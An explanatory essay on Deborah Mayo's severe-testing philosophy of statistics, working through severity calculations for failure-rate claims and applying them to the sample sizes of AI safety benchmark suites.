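# Severe testing and error statistics: when test results refute or support a claimed failure rate

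## What severe testing is and where it came from

Severe testing is a philosophy of evidence that Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, has developed since the early 1990s, partly with the econometrician Aris Spanos. It holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it wrong if it were wrong. Mayo uses the term "error statistics" both for this philosophy and for the statistical methods that judge an inference by how often the procedure behind it would lead to wrong conclusions. The idea applies to any conclusion drawn from a test, including safety tests of AI systems.

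A developer might claim that an AI system never does X, where X is a specified failure such as giving out working instructions for a weapon. Or the developer might claim that it does X at most once in 1,000 trials, where a trial is one unit of testing, such as a prompt, a sampled response or a whole session. If a tester sees X happen once, that logically refutes the first claim, just as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". The second claim is not refuted, because it allows some failures and this may be one of them.

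Most serious claims about AI systems give a rate, or should. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on how to test AI, illustrates this with an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon. One such mistake doesn't show that the classifier is defective, and users may be content if it errs once in 10,000 cases. But then it is not obvious what would refute or support a claimed rate. Logic alone can't settle either question, so the tester also needs probability.

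### Error probabilities

The usual model is the one for tossing a coin that may be biased. Each trial either produces the failure or doesn't, the probability of failure is the same on every trial, and the outcome of one trial makes no difference to the next. That fixed probability is the failure rate, p. Nobody observes p directly. A tester observes a count, say 3 failures in 1,000 trials, and reasons back from the count to the rate. (Real tests of AI systems often strain these assumptions: a thousand rewordings of one prompt are hardly a thousand independent trials.)

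In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo introduces the p-value with a story about the statistician R. A. Fisher. In the 1920s Muriel Bristol-Roach turned down a cup of tea from Fisher because he had put the milk in first, and he set out to test whether she could taste the difference. Suppose she judges 16 cups and gets 9 right. If she were guessing, with a 0.5 probability of being right on each cup, she would get 9 or more right about 40% of the time. That 0.4 is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as discordant with the tested hypothesis (here, that she is guessing) as the one observed, if that hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.4 is little evidence that she can taste the difference. Getting all 16 right would have a p-value of 1 in 65,536.

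The same reasoning works for failures. Suppose the hypothesis is that the system's failure probability, p, is at most 1 in 1,000. Before looking at any data, the tester decides to run 1,000 trials and reject the hypothesis if there are four or more failures. Rejecting the hypothesis when it is true is called a type I error. If p is exactly 1 in 1,000, the worst case the hypothesis allows, four or more failures occur about 1.9% of the time. The significance level is the maximum probability of a type I error that the tester chose in advance to accept. At the customary 5% level, a threshold of four failures is acceptable, but a threshold of three is not, because three or more failures would occur about 8% of the time.

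The rule can also fail to reject the hypothesis when it is false, which is a type II error. How often that happens depends on how far the true rate is above the claimed limit. If the true rate is 5 in 1,000, the rule rejects the hypothesis about 74% of the time, which is the test's power against that alternative. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, double the claimed limit, the power is only about 14%.

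Error probabilities describe how often a procedure would lead to a mistaken conclusion if somebody repeated it many times. People often misread them as the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### From Popper to Mayo

The demand for severe tests comes from Karl Popper, the philosopher who put falsification at the centre of scientific method. Popper held that accumulating instances that agree with a theory does little to support it, and that observations support it only if they come from serious attempts to refute it. Most scientists would agree, but Popper lacked a way to tell a serious attempt from a weak one.

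Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, examines Popper's attempts to define a severe test. His working criterion was that the theory fits the result and its existing rivals do not predict it. This is weaker than requiring that the result be improbable if the theory were false, because "false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of yet, and some of these may fit the result equally well. So a theory could count as the best tested in its field when hardly anyone had probed it, for instance because it was the first one proposed. Popper saw that his formulas were incomplete and added that the result must come from sincere efforts to overthrow the theory, but he then wrote that this requirement "cannot be formalized".

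Popper's rejection of induction created a further difficulty for him. To call a test severe is to say that it would probably catch a false theory, and without induction he had no way to support such a claim about the test's reliability. According to Mayo, he once wrote to her that he regretted not studying statistics.

Statisticians had already built most of what Popper needed. Fisher gave scientists significance tests with p-values. In papers of 1928 and 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added an explicit alternative hypothesis, and with it type II errors and power. A tester could then work out beforehand how likely a test was to miss a departure of a given size. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of Popper's school, remarked in a footnote that the Neyman–Pearson approach rests on falsificationism, but neither he nor Popper made explicit use of Neyman and Pearson's tests.

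The statisticians disagreed about what tests were for. Neyman presented a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps whoever follows it from being wrong too often in the long run. Fisher thought this might suit a factory that wants to speed up production but not a scientist who wants to draw a correct conclusion. Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, presents this complaint alongside evidence that Neyman's own applied work was less rigid than his slogans. Pearson was never comfortable with the behavioural interpretation either. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, cites a 1974 letter in which Pearson points to signs of an evidential interpretation in his papers and regrets that he and Neyman had not spelled out the difference between the two.

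In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Mayo proposed that error probabilities matter because they show how capable a test was of finding a particular mistake. Popper had used the word "severe" without a measure of this capability. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, worked out how to assess severity for standard tests, using the actual result as well as the threshold fixed in advance. The 2018 book applies the argument to the disputes over why so many published findings fail to replicate. In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo repeats an earlier remark that no statistical methodology yet includes severity, although some statistical writing has begun to use it. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), for example, applies severity to real problems alongside Fisher's tests and those of Neyman and Pearson.

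### The weak and the strong requirement

Mayo starts from the weak severity requirement, a minimal demand that she expects nearly everyone to accept. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little or no chance of finding the claim wrong even if it was wrong. She calls cases that violate this requirement "bad evidence, no test".

Her example in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 patients signed up for cancer treatment that would be tailored to their tumours using a statistical model. To check such a model, researchers hold back part of the data and see how well the model predicts it. A student who worked on the project warned that the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best in this check, and had dropped over half of the original samples. When researchers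 at another cancer centre kept the held-back data separate from the data used to build the model, the model predicted no better than chance. The model did agree with the data in the original check, but that agreement was more or less bound to occur whether the model worked or not.

A test can fail the weak requirement without any such selection if it is too small. Suppose a developer runs 20 trials, sees no failures, and offers this as evidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. A system that failed five times as often would still have about a 90% chance of completing all 20 trials without a failure.

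The weak requirement can only disqualify a result as evidence for a claim. Mayo says that readers who accept only this requirement can still follow much of her argument, but she also defends a positive counterpart, the strong severity requirement. Under it, a result is evidence for a claim if the claim passes a test that was highly capable of finding flaws in it, or discrepancies from it, and that found few or none. A discrepancy is how far the true value lies from the claimed value.

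Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, illustrate this with a man named George, who weighs himself on several good scales before and after a stay in Paris. No scale registers a change, although all of them easily detect the difference when he picks up a 0.1-pound potato. This is good evidence that George has gained no more than some small amount that the scales would easily have detected, but it is no evidence that he has gained nothing at all. Someone who still doubts the result has to suppose that the scales work for objects of known weight and all err in the same direction only when George steps on them.

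In the 2006 paper Mayo and Spanos turn the requirement into two conditions. A hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if:

- (S-1) x agrees with H; and
- (S-2) were H false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agrees with H less well than x does.

The probability in S-2 is the severity with which the claim has passed the test, written SEV(claim). This is the probability that the test would have given a result less favourable to the claim than the one observed, if the claim were false.

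Their informal example is a student who gets a very high score on a demanding exam. The score agrees with the claim that she has mastered the material, which satisfies S-1. A student who had not mastered most of the material would be very unlikely to score so high, which satisfies S-2, so the score is good evidence of her mastery. If the exam had been easy, or if the questions had leaked, the same score would still satisfy S-1, but plenty of students without any mastery would have done as well, and her teachers would learn little from her score.

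### Three jobs for probability

Mayo and Spanos think the score matters because the teachers want to know about this student. One could defend the teachers' inference by saying that people who always infer mastery from such scores will seldom be wrong. Mayo and Spanos don't dispute this, but they think the teachers want to know about the student rather than their own long-run record. The example reflects a disagreement over what probability is for in statistics, on which Mayo distinguishes three views.

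Probabilism uses probability to measure how strongly to believe a claim, or how well data support it. Bayesian statistics, the best-known form, starts with a probability for the claim and revises it as data come in. For the AI system, the result would be a statement such as "there is a 90% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The performance view, which Neyman took in his official statements, uses probability to control how often a method errs over many uses. Its result would be closer to a guarantee that a given certification rule will pass no more than 5% of the systems that fail too often. Mayo's view, which she calls probativism, uses probability to assess how well a test has probed a claim. The question is then whether this test would have shown more failures if this system's failure rate had been higher than claimed.

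A claim can seem probable without having been tested well. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, long before they tested for it well, around 2012. The Duke researchers may have believed firmly in their model, but that did not improve their test. Performance comes closer to what Mayo wants, though she treats it as necessary but not sufficient. She grants that it is all that matters for some jobs, such as choosing which of tens of millions of particle collisions to record. She also accepts that performance has become more important with AI and machine learning, but insists that drawing inferences about a specific claim remains a separate task. Safety testing seems to need both. A regulator who certifies hundreds of systems a year has good reason to care about the error rate of the certifying rule, while a hospital about to install one of those systems wants to know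 about that particular system.

A review of Mayo's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews ranks it among the most important works in philosophy of science of the past 25 years, but objects to this classification. Mayo groups Bayesians, who ask what to believe, with likelihoodists, who ask only which of two hypotheses the data favour, under "probabilism", and the reviewer considers these to be different questions. The objection is fair to the label but weakens Mayo's main contrast less. On her account, once the data are in, both camps disregard the results that the test could have produced but didn't, and severity depends on those results.

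### Supporting a low rate and refuting one

S-1 and S-2 describe what it takes to support a claim. They also cover refutation, because refuting a claim means supporting its denial. According to Mayo, the same notion of severity applies to both once the tester replaces the claim to be inferred with its denial. This swap is easy to get wrong, so it is worth working through step by step for the claim that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials.

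A test supports the claim only if it shows few failures (S-1) and would very probably have shown more if the failure rate were higher than 1 in 1,000 by an amount that matters (S-2).

To refute the developer's claim, the tester has to support its denial, "the rate is above 1 in 1,000". A result with many failures agrees with that conclusion, and the conclusion is false if the rate is really 1 in 1,000 or less. S-2 therefore requires that, if the rate were that low, the test would very probably have shown fewer failures than it did. Mayo and Spanos make the general point that when the p-value is 0.01, a smaller departure from the tested hypothesis would have come up 99% of the time if that hypothesis were true, and that this supports the inference that there is some departure.

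People often confuse the two and conclude that a failure refutes the claimed rate if the test would probably have caught failures in a bad system. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 trials produce one failure. A system that failed once in 100 trials would have had a more than 99.99% chance of showing at least one failure, so the test was very likely to catch a system that bad. But a system with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would also show at least one failure about 63% of the time, so one failure doesn't refute the claim. Four failures would be evidence against it, because a system that met the claim would show fewer than four at least 98% of the time.

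The opposite mistake is to treat a result with no recorded failures as support for a low failure rate because a low rate makes such a result likely. With few trials, as with the 20 above, a rate several times higher also makes it likely.

Because S-2 refers to the test, the result and the claim, severity is a property of all three together. Mayo points out that the question "how severe is this test?" is incomplete until someone specifies the claim and the data. In the earlier example of four failures in 1,000 trials, the claim that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 passes with severity of about 0.98. The severity is about 0.86 for the claim that the rate is above 2 in 1,000, and only about 0.26 for the claim that it is above 5 in 1,000. The same four failures are therefore strong evidence against the developer's figure but give almost no reason to think the true rate is more than five times that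 figure.

The 0.98 is how often the test would show fewer than four failures if the rate were 1 in 1,000. It is not the probability that the rate is above 1 in 1,000. On Mayo's view, the rate is a fixed fact about the system, and the claim about it is either true or false. Calculating a probability for the claim requires also knowing how probable it was before the test. If nearly all systems of this type meet the limit, the claim that this one exceeds it may pass with high severity and still be improbable. This is the core of Bayesian critics' base-rate objection to Mayo.

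## Calculating severity, and how it differs from significance and power

The severities given so far for four failures in 1,000 trials (0.98, 0.86 and 0.26) were all calculated the same way, starting from the supposition that the claim is false. Mayo and Spanos demonstrate the calculation on an average rather than a count, which makes the arithmetic simpler.

In their example, a tester wants to know whether the true mean of some quantity, μ, is above 12. (They suggest imagining the concentration of lead in blood.) The hypothesis under test is that μ is at most 12. Single measurements vary around μ with a standard deviation of 2, and the tester averages 100 of them. An average of 100 varies much less than a single measurement: its standard deviation, or standard error, is 2/√100 = 0.2. The test statistic, d, is the number of standard errors by which the sample mean exceeds 12:

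d(X) = (X̄ − 12) / 0.2

At a significance level of 2.5%, the tester rejects the hypothesis if d is above 1.96, which corresponds to a sample mean above about 12.4. In the formulas below, X stands for any data the test might have produced and x0 for the data it did produce. For example, P(d(X) > 1.5; μ1) is the probability that d is above 1.5 if the true mean is μ1.

### When the result is not significant

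Suppose the sample mean is 12.3, so that d is 1.5. This is below the cut-off, so the tester doesn't reject the hypothesis (in Neyman and Pearson's language, "accepts" it). Mayo and Spanos imagine a Ms Rosy, who concludes that the true mean is at most 12.1.

Her claim is that μ ≤ 12.1. A sample mean higher than 12.3 would have been less favourable to it, so the severity is the probability of getting one if her claim is false. The general formula for a claim of this form is:

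SEV(μ ≤ μ1) = P(d(X) > d(x0); μ1)

If the true mean were 12.1, a sample mean of 12.3 would be one standard error too high. Sample means exceed the true mean by more than that only about 16% of the time, so Ms Rosy's claim passes with a severity of 0.16. Even if the true mean were right at her limit, measurements like hers would give a result at least this reassuring 84% of the time.

The formula uses the boundary value, 12.1, although her claim is false only for means above it. A sample mean above 12.3 becomes more probable as the true mean rises above 12.1, so the severity can't be lower than the value calculated at 12.1.

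Ms Rosy has committed the fallacy of acceptance, which is to treat a failure to reject a hypothesis as good evidence that it is true, or nearly true. Her data do support weaker claims. "μ ≤ 12.5" passes with a severity of 0.84, "μ ≤ 12.63" with 0.95, and "μ ≤ 13" with more than 0.999. The data are even some evidence against her own claim. For an average, the severities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so "μ > 12.1" passes with 0.84.

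In *Connections between statistical practice in elementary particle physics and the severity concept* (2020), the physicist Robert Cousins describes a case where this matters. Two experiments, LSND and MiniBooNE, claimed evidence of neutrinos changing type by way of a hypothetical "sterile" neutrino. In 2013 a third experiment, ICARUS, reported data compatible with no such effect. But ICARUS wasn't sensitive enough to exclude the values that the other two favoured, so its negative result didn't refute their claim.

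In a 1955 reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Neyman called it "a little rash" to regard a hypothesis as confirmed because a reliable test had failed to reject it. He advised looking at the test's power first. Failing to detect an important discrepancy means little if the test had little chance of detecting it, but means much more if the power was above, say, 0.95.

This is much better than Ms Rosy's reasoning, but it is coarse. Suppose the smallest discrepancy that matters is 0.2. The test's power against a true mean of 12.2 is only 0.169, so by Neyman's standard no result below the cut-off is good evidence that the mean is under 12.2. But a sample mean of 11.8 surely is good evidence, because if the true mean were 12.2, the sample mean would come out above 11.8 about 97.7% of the time. A sample mean of 12.39, which only just misses the cut-off, is weak evidence, and the severity of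 "μ ≤ 12.2" is then only 0.171. The power is 0.169 in both cases because it depends on the cut-off and not on where the result fell. Mayo and the statistician David Cox also argue, in *Frequentist Statistics as a Theory of Inductive Inference* (2006), that power is a property of the rejection region the tester fixed beforehand, not of the data under analysis.

Mayo and Spanos therefore replace the cut-off in the power formula with the observed result, and they briefly call the resulting quantity "attained power". Glymour disputes this reading of severity in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*. Ordinary power is the lowest severity that a result can give when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis. Power and severity are easy to confuse. Cosma Shalizi admits to having done so in his review of Mayo's 1996 book, and thanks her for the correction.

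### When the result is significant

Now suppose the sample mean is 12.4, so that d is 2.0 and the tester rejects the hypothesis. The claims of interest are now that the true mean is above some value, and lower sample means are the less favourable results:

SEV(μ > μ1) = P(d(X) ≤ d(x0); μ1)

The claim "μ > 12" passes with a severity of 0.977 (1 minus the p-value), but it means only that there is some discrepancy from 12. "μ > 12.2" passes with a severity of 0.84. "μ > 12.5" passes with a severity of only 0.309, because if the true mean were 12.5, about 69% of samples would have a mean higher than 12.4.

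The fallacy of rejection is inferring a large discrepancy from a significant result without checking whether the data indicate one that large. A related mistake is to infer a particular explanation for the discrepancy. If μ is the mean level of lead in blood, rejecting "μ ≤ 12" gives no reason to blame the water pipes, because the test compared values of the mean, not causes.

Power is misleading here in a different way, because a significant result from a test with high power against some mean isn't necessarily good evidence of a mean that large. The test's power against a true mean of 12.5 is about 0.7, so significant results are common when the true mean is 12.5, and a result that barely reaches significance can't be good evidence that the mean is higher still. The greater the power against some value, the less severely a just-significant result tests the claim that the true mean exceeds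 it. High power is therefore desirable when the result is negative, but when the result is positive it is a reason to be careful about how large a discrepancy to infer.

The value under test, 12, does not affect these calculations, because d(X) is greater than d(x0) exactly when another sample has a higher mean than the observed one. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers consider this a defect. They discuss an example from Mayo in which a body of water has an average reading of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1. The tested hypothesis is that the true mean is at most 150, and "μ > 153" passes with a severity of 0.16. They point out that the severity would also be 0.16 if the tested limit were 100 instead of 150, which they find contrary to any intuition about severe testing.

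Mayo replies that the tested value remains part of the test statistic and the report. If 100 were normal, a reading 50 standard errors above it would make people suspect the thermometer. The reading still wouldn't be evidence that the water is hotter than 153, because a true mean of 153 would usually produce a reading above 152.

The critics are right about the arithmetic, but it seems more a convenience than a defect. Mayo notes that a tester could swap the null and alternative hypotheses without changing which claims pass severely. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* (Spanos, 2024) uses severity to answer the complaint that the choice of null and alternative is arbitrary. So a hospital that cares about a 1% limit on the failure rate can reuse the results of a test that the developer designed around 0.1%.

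### The same p-value in a larger sample

A p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence of a large discrepancy when it comes from a larger sample. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so a sample mean closer to 12 is enough to reach the same significance level. Many people instead take the p-value from the larger sample as stronger evidence against the hypothesis, and Mayo and Spanos cite a 1963 study that documented this belief among psychologists.

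Suppose that samples of three different sizes all give d = 1.96:

| Measurements | Sample mean | SEV(μ > 12.1) | SEV(μ > 12.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.78 | 0.956 | 0.928 |
| 100 | 12.39 | 0.928 | 0.831 |
| 400 | 12.20 | 0.831 | 0.484 |

(A caption in the 2006 paper gives 0.933, 0.833 and 0.500 for "μ > 12.1". Those figures fit "μ > 12.2", apart from some rounding, so the caption seems to name the wrong claim. The argument is unaffected.)

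With 10,000 measurements, a sample mean of 12.04 would be significant at the same level, and "μ > 12.1" would pass with a severity of about 0.001. A test will very probably detect any discrepancy that exists if the sample is large enough, including discrepancies too small to matter. Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, recommends severity as the remedy because it assesses particular discrepancies instead of only labelling a result "significant".

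This problem arises in practice with AI systems, because automated testing makes very large samples easy to collect. If the claim is again that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials, four failures in 1,000 trials have a p-value of about 0.019, and 122 failures in 100,000 trials have a p-value of about 0.018. After the smaller test, the claim that the rate is above 2 in 1,000 passes with a severity of 0.86. After the larger test, its severity is practically zero, because a system with that rate would have failed about 200 times. The larger test shows that the true rate is probably slightly higher than the developer's figure, but it rules out a rate as high as 2 in 1,000.

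Another objection is that a false claim can pass with high severity when the sample is small. With 25 measurements, the tester rejects "μ ≤ 12" only if the sample mean reaches 12.78. If the true mean is 12.1, the sample mean must overshoot it by at least 0.68, and whenever it does, the false claim "μ > 12.1" passes with a severity of at least 0.956. Rochefort-Maranda (2022), in *The severity score is fundamentally flawed*, objects that severity favours rejections that are due to sampling error, and connects this with the "winner's curse", the tendency of significant results from small studies to exaggerate effects. Spanos (2022), in *Severity and Trustworthy Evidence*, had called an earlier version of the criticism meritless, arguing that trustworthy evidence depends on valid assumptions, a good procedure and an adequate sample size.

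Both sides have a point, I think it fair to put it, only if one separates two situations.

If the true mean is 12.1, readers who see every result will see a sample mean of 12.78 or more about 4.4% of the time, as a severity of 0.956 implies. But if journals publish only the significant results, readers see only the overestimates, and 0.956 no longer describes how often such results mislead them.

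### Counting failures

The same reasoning applies to failure counts. Let X now be the number of failures in a test and x the number observed. For a claim that the rate is at most p1, results with more failures are less favourable. For a claim that it is above p1, results with fewer failures are:

SEV(p ≤ p1) = P(X > x; p1)

SEV(p > p1) = P(X < x; p1)

The second formula has "<" where the formula for averages had "≤", because a count can easily repeat and a result equal to the observed one isn't less favourable. For an average, either symbol works, because the probability of getting exactly the same average again is zero.

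Suppose a tester runs 100 trials to test the claim that a system fails at most 0.1% of the time, and rejects the claim if there are two or more failures. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, two or more failures occur about 0.5% of the time. Rejecting at one failure would exceed a 5% significance level, because at least one failure would occur about 9.5% of the time. A result of zero or one failure is therefore "not significant".

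Now suppose that a rate above 1% would be unacceptable. The test's power against a rate of 1% is 0.264, whichever of the two results occurs. The severities differ:

| Claim | Severity after no failures | Severity after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| p ≤ 1% | 0.634 | 0.264 |
| p ≤ 3% | 0.952 | 0.805 |
| p ≤ 5% | 0.994 | 0.963 |

A system with a 1% failure rate has a 0.634 chance of failing at least once in 100 trials and a 0.264 chance of failing at least twice. The second figure equals the power because one failure falls just short of the threshold. A tester who reported only the power would understate what a test with no failures had shown.

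Neither result gives much support to the developer's claim of 0.1%, even though the test "accepts" the claim both times. With no failures, the claim passes with a severity of less than 0.1, because a system with a failure rate slightly above 0.1% would also complete 100 trials without a failure about nine times in ten. The data support a limit of about 3% after no failures and about 5% after one.

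One failure in 100 trials is also poor evidence that the rate is above 1%. That claim passes with a severity of only 0.366, the probability of no failures if the rate is 1%. This and the 0.264 for "p ≤ 1%" add up to 0.63 rather than 1, because the 0.37 probability of exactly one failure counts towards neither. With counts, then, a claim and its denial can both have low severity on the same data, so low severity for one is no reason to infer the other.

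### Confidence limits

A statistician might object that none of this is new. A 95% upper confidence limit comes from a procedure whose bounds are correct 95% of the time. For a sample mean of 12.3, that limit is 12.63, which is also where the severity of Ms Rosy's weaker claims reached 0.95. The severity of "μ ≤ μ1" is always the confidence level at which μ1 would be the upper limit, and the severity of "μ > μ1" is always the level at which μ1 would be the lower limit.

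Cousins makes this case from particle physics, where searches for new particles often find nothing and physicists publish upper limits on what they might have missed. He approached Mayo's work thinking, "If it is really useful, we are probably already doing something equivalent", and concluded that numerically they were. His field's software finds an upper limit by stepping through possible values and treating each as the null hypothesis of a test in the opposite direction. Mayo insists that a severity analysis leaves the original hypotheses unchanged. Cousins accepts that this may matter philosophically, but observes that the code runs as if they had changed. In the primer *Severity Testing*, Perezgonzalez (2020) proposes confidence intervals as a simple way to assess severity.

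Mayo and Spanos accept the mathematical connection but object that a confidence interval treats all the values inside it alike, whereas severity is assessed separately for each value. With a sample mean of 12.4, the 97.5% lower limit is 12, so the interval contains every value above 12, including 12.5 and higher values. It doesn't show that the data are poor evidence for "μ > 12.5". The two-sided 95% interval, from 12 to 12.8, has the same drawback. A value is inside the interval if the data fail to reject it, and as Ms Rosy's case shows, failing to reject a value is not the same as having evidence for it.

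This is a good reply to publishing a single interval at a single level. It is weaker against publishing limits at many levels, which would contain all the same numbers and which Mayo and Cox themselves recommend. The remaining disagreement, between performance and probativism, is over whether the 95% describes how often the procedure gives correct bounds or how well the test has probed this particular bound, and no calculation will settle it.

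Testers can get severities for failure counts directly from one-sided exact confidence limits for a proportion, which most statistical software can calculate. Each end of the usual two-sided 95% interval, taken alone, corresponds to a severity of 0.975 rather than 0.95.

### The steps

The calculation takes five steps. Suppose that a system fails twice in 100 trials and a reviewer concludes that its failure rate is above 0.5%.

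1. State the claim as a bound on the rate. Here it is "p > 0.5%".
2. State its denial, which is "p ≤ 0.5%".
3. Order the possible results by how favourable they are to the claim. More failures favour this one, so the results less favourable than two failures are one failure and none. For a claim that the rate is at most some value, the order is the reverse.
4. Calculate the probability of the less favourable results at the boundary between the claim and its denial. At a rate of exactly 0.5%, the probability of no failures is 0.606 and that of one failure is 0.304, so the severity is 0.91.
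5. Repeat the calculation for several bounds. "p > 0.1%" passes with a severity of 0.995, "p > 1%" with 0.74 and "p > 2%" with 0.40.

The fifth step guards against both fallacies. Mayo asks testers to report at least one inference that the data do not warrant. For an average, she suggests the claim that the true mean is higher than the observed one, which always has a severity of 0.5. In the reviewer's case, the unwarranted inference could be "p > 2%", because two failures in 100 trials are poor evidence that the true failure rate is higher than the observed 2%.

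Mayo and Spanos set no universal threshold for high severity and suggest reporting a handful of benchmarks instead. Severity figures also depend on the model used to calculate them, so Mayo calls the result only an "indication" of severity until the tester has checked the model's assumptions.

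## Judging a safety test that found no failures

A developer who sees no failures in testing can report a harmless rate of 100% whether the test had 50 trials or 50,000. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% use pass–fail proportions as their main or only measure, typically without confidence intervals. For a clean result, meaning a test of n trials with no recorded failure, the missing interval takes one line to calculate.

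The severity of a claim that the failure rate is at most p1 is the probability of more failures than the test showed, if the rate were p1. After a clean result, that means at least one failure. On a single trial, a system with that rate avoids failing with probability 1 − p1. If the trials are independent, it avoids failing on all n of them with probability (1 − p1)^n, which gives:

SEV(p ≤ p1) = 1 − (1 − p1)^n

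Suppose a system completes 520 trials without a failure. A system with a 1% failure rate would do this with probability 0.99^520, or about 0.005, so the claim that the failure rate is at most 1% passes with a severity of 0.995. A system with a 0.1% failure rate would do it with probability 0.594, so the claim that the rate is at most 0.1% passes with a severity of only 0.406.

| Clean trials | p ≤ 1% | p ≤ 0.1% | p ≤ 0.01% | p ≤ 0.001% |
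|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 300 | 0.951 | 0.259 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 520 | 0.995 | 0.406 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | >0.999 | 0.632 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 3,000 | >0.999 | 0.950 | 0.259 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.632 | 0.095 |
| 30,000 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.950 | 0.259 |
| 100,000 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.632 |

Tests of different sizes can have the same severity because severity depends almost entirely on n × p1, the number of failures expected if the rate were at the limit. When that number is 1, the severity is about 0.63, whether the test has 1,000 trials and a limit of 0.1% or 100,000 trials and a limit of 0.001%. When it is 3, the severity is about 0.95.

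At p1 = 0, the formula gives a severity of 0 for any n, so a test that finds no failures is not evidence that the system never fails, no matter how many trials it includes.

A run of 520 clean trials supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 failure in 174 trials, which is the lowest limit that passes with a severity of 0.95. But a system with any failure rate below about 0.13%, or 1 in 750, would more likely than not have completed the test without a failure.

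(All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure if one had occurred. A grader that overlooks failures makes the true severity lower than the formula's.)

### The rule of three and planning a test

The 0.57% comes from setting the severity to 0.95 and solving for the limit:

(1 − p1)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p1) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p1 is small, ln(1 − p1) ≈ −p1, so p1 ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is therefore about 3 divided by n, which is known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Doctors had the same problem with small trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect.

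Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials to plan for:

| Limit to support | Severity 0.90 | Severity 0.95 | Severity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the severity from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about 50% more trials, but making the limit on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

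These trial counts are enough only if no trial fails, and a system that meets the limit may still fail during the test. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the tester plans 2,995 trials. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing them without a failure. A system with a tenth of the limit's failure rate has a 74% chance. A developer who expects a failure rate near the limit should probably plan a larger test that allows for a failure. With about 4,750 trials, "p ≤ 0.1%" passes with a severity of 0.95 even if one trial fails.

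### Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites

In July 2026 Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, audited eight widely used evaluation suites, which are fixed sets of prompts or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For the statistical part of the audit, Kaur used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed harm rates, mostly based on published estimates, without running the suites on any model. Kaur assumed a rate of 1% for a current leading model and 8% for a category of harm that models produce often.

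Kaur's "false-certification probability" is the chance that a model with harm rate p would complete a suite of n trials without a harmful output. It equals (1 − p)^n, which is one minus the severity with which a clean result supports the claim that the harm rate is at most p. The table below recalculates this probability for five of the suites, and the results match Kaur's figures where there are any.

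| Suite | Prompts | False certification at 0.1% | SEV(p ≤ 0.1%) | SEV(p ≤ 1%) | Limit at severity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 77.9% | 0.221 | 0.919 | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% | 0.269 | 0.957 | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67.0% | 0.330 | 0.982 | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% | 0.406 | 0.995 | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 12.2% | 0.878 | >0.999 | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to support a limit of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, and thinks that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless have overcorrected. This seems right as far as sample size goes. If a category of harm has a rate around 1 in 10,000, a run on AdvBench with no failures supports only a limit of 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that laboratories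 publish that limit instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench. This is not the probability that a model that showed no failures is unsafe.

The suites count different things as failures. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses 250 safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so "failure" in those rows doesn't mean a harmful output. The table shows what claims about the failure rate a suite of each size could support, using that suite's definition of failure.

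A reader who doubts the assumed harm rates, such as the 1% failure rate for leading models, can still use the table, because a severity calculation uses the limit that somebody wants to claim rather than a guess at the true rate.

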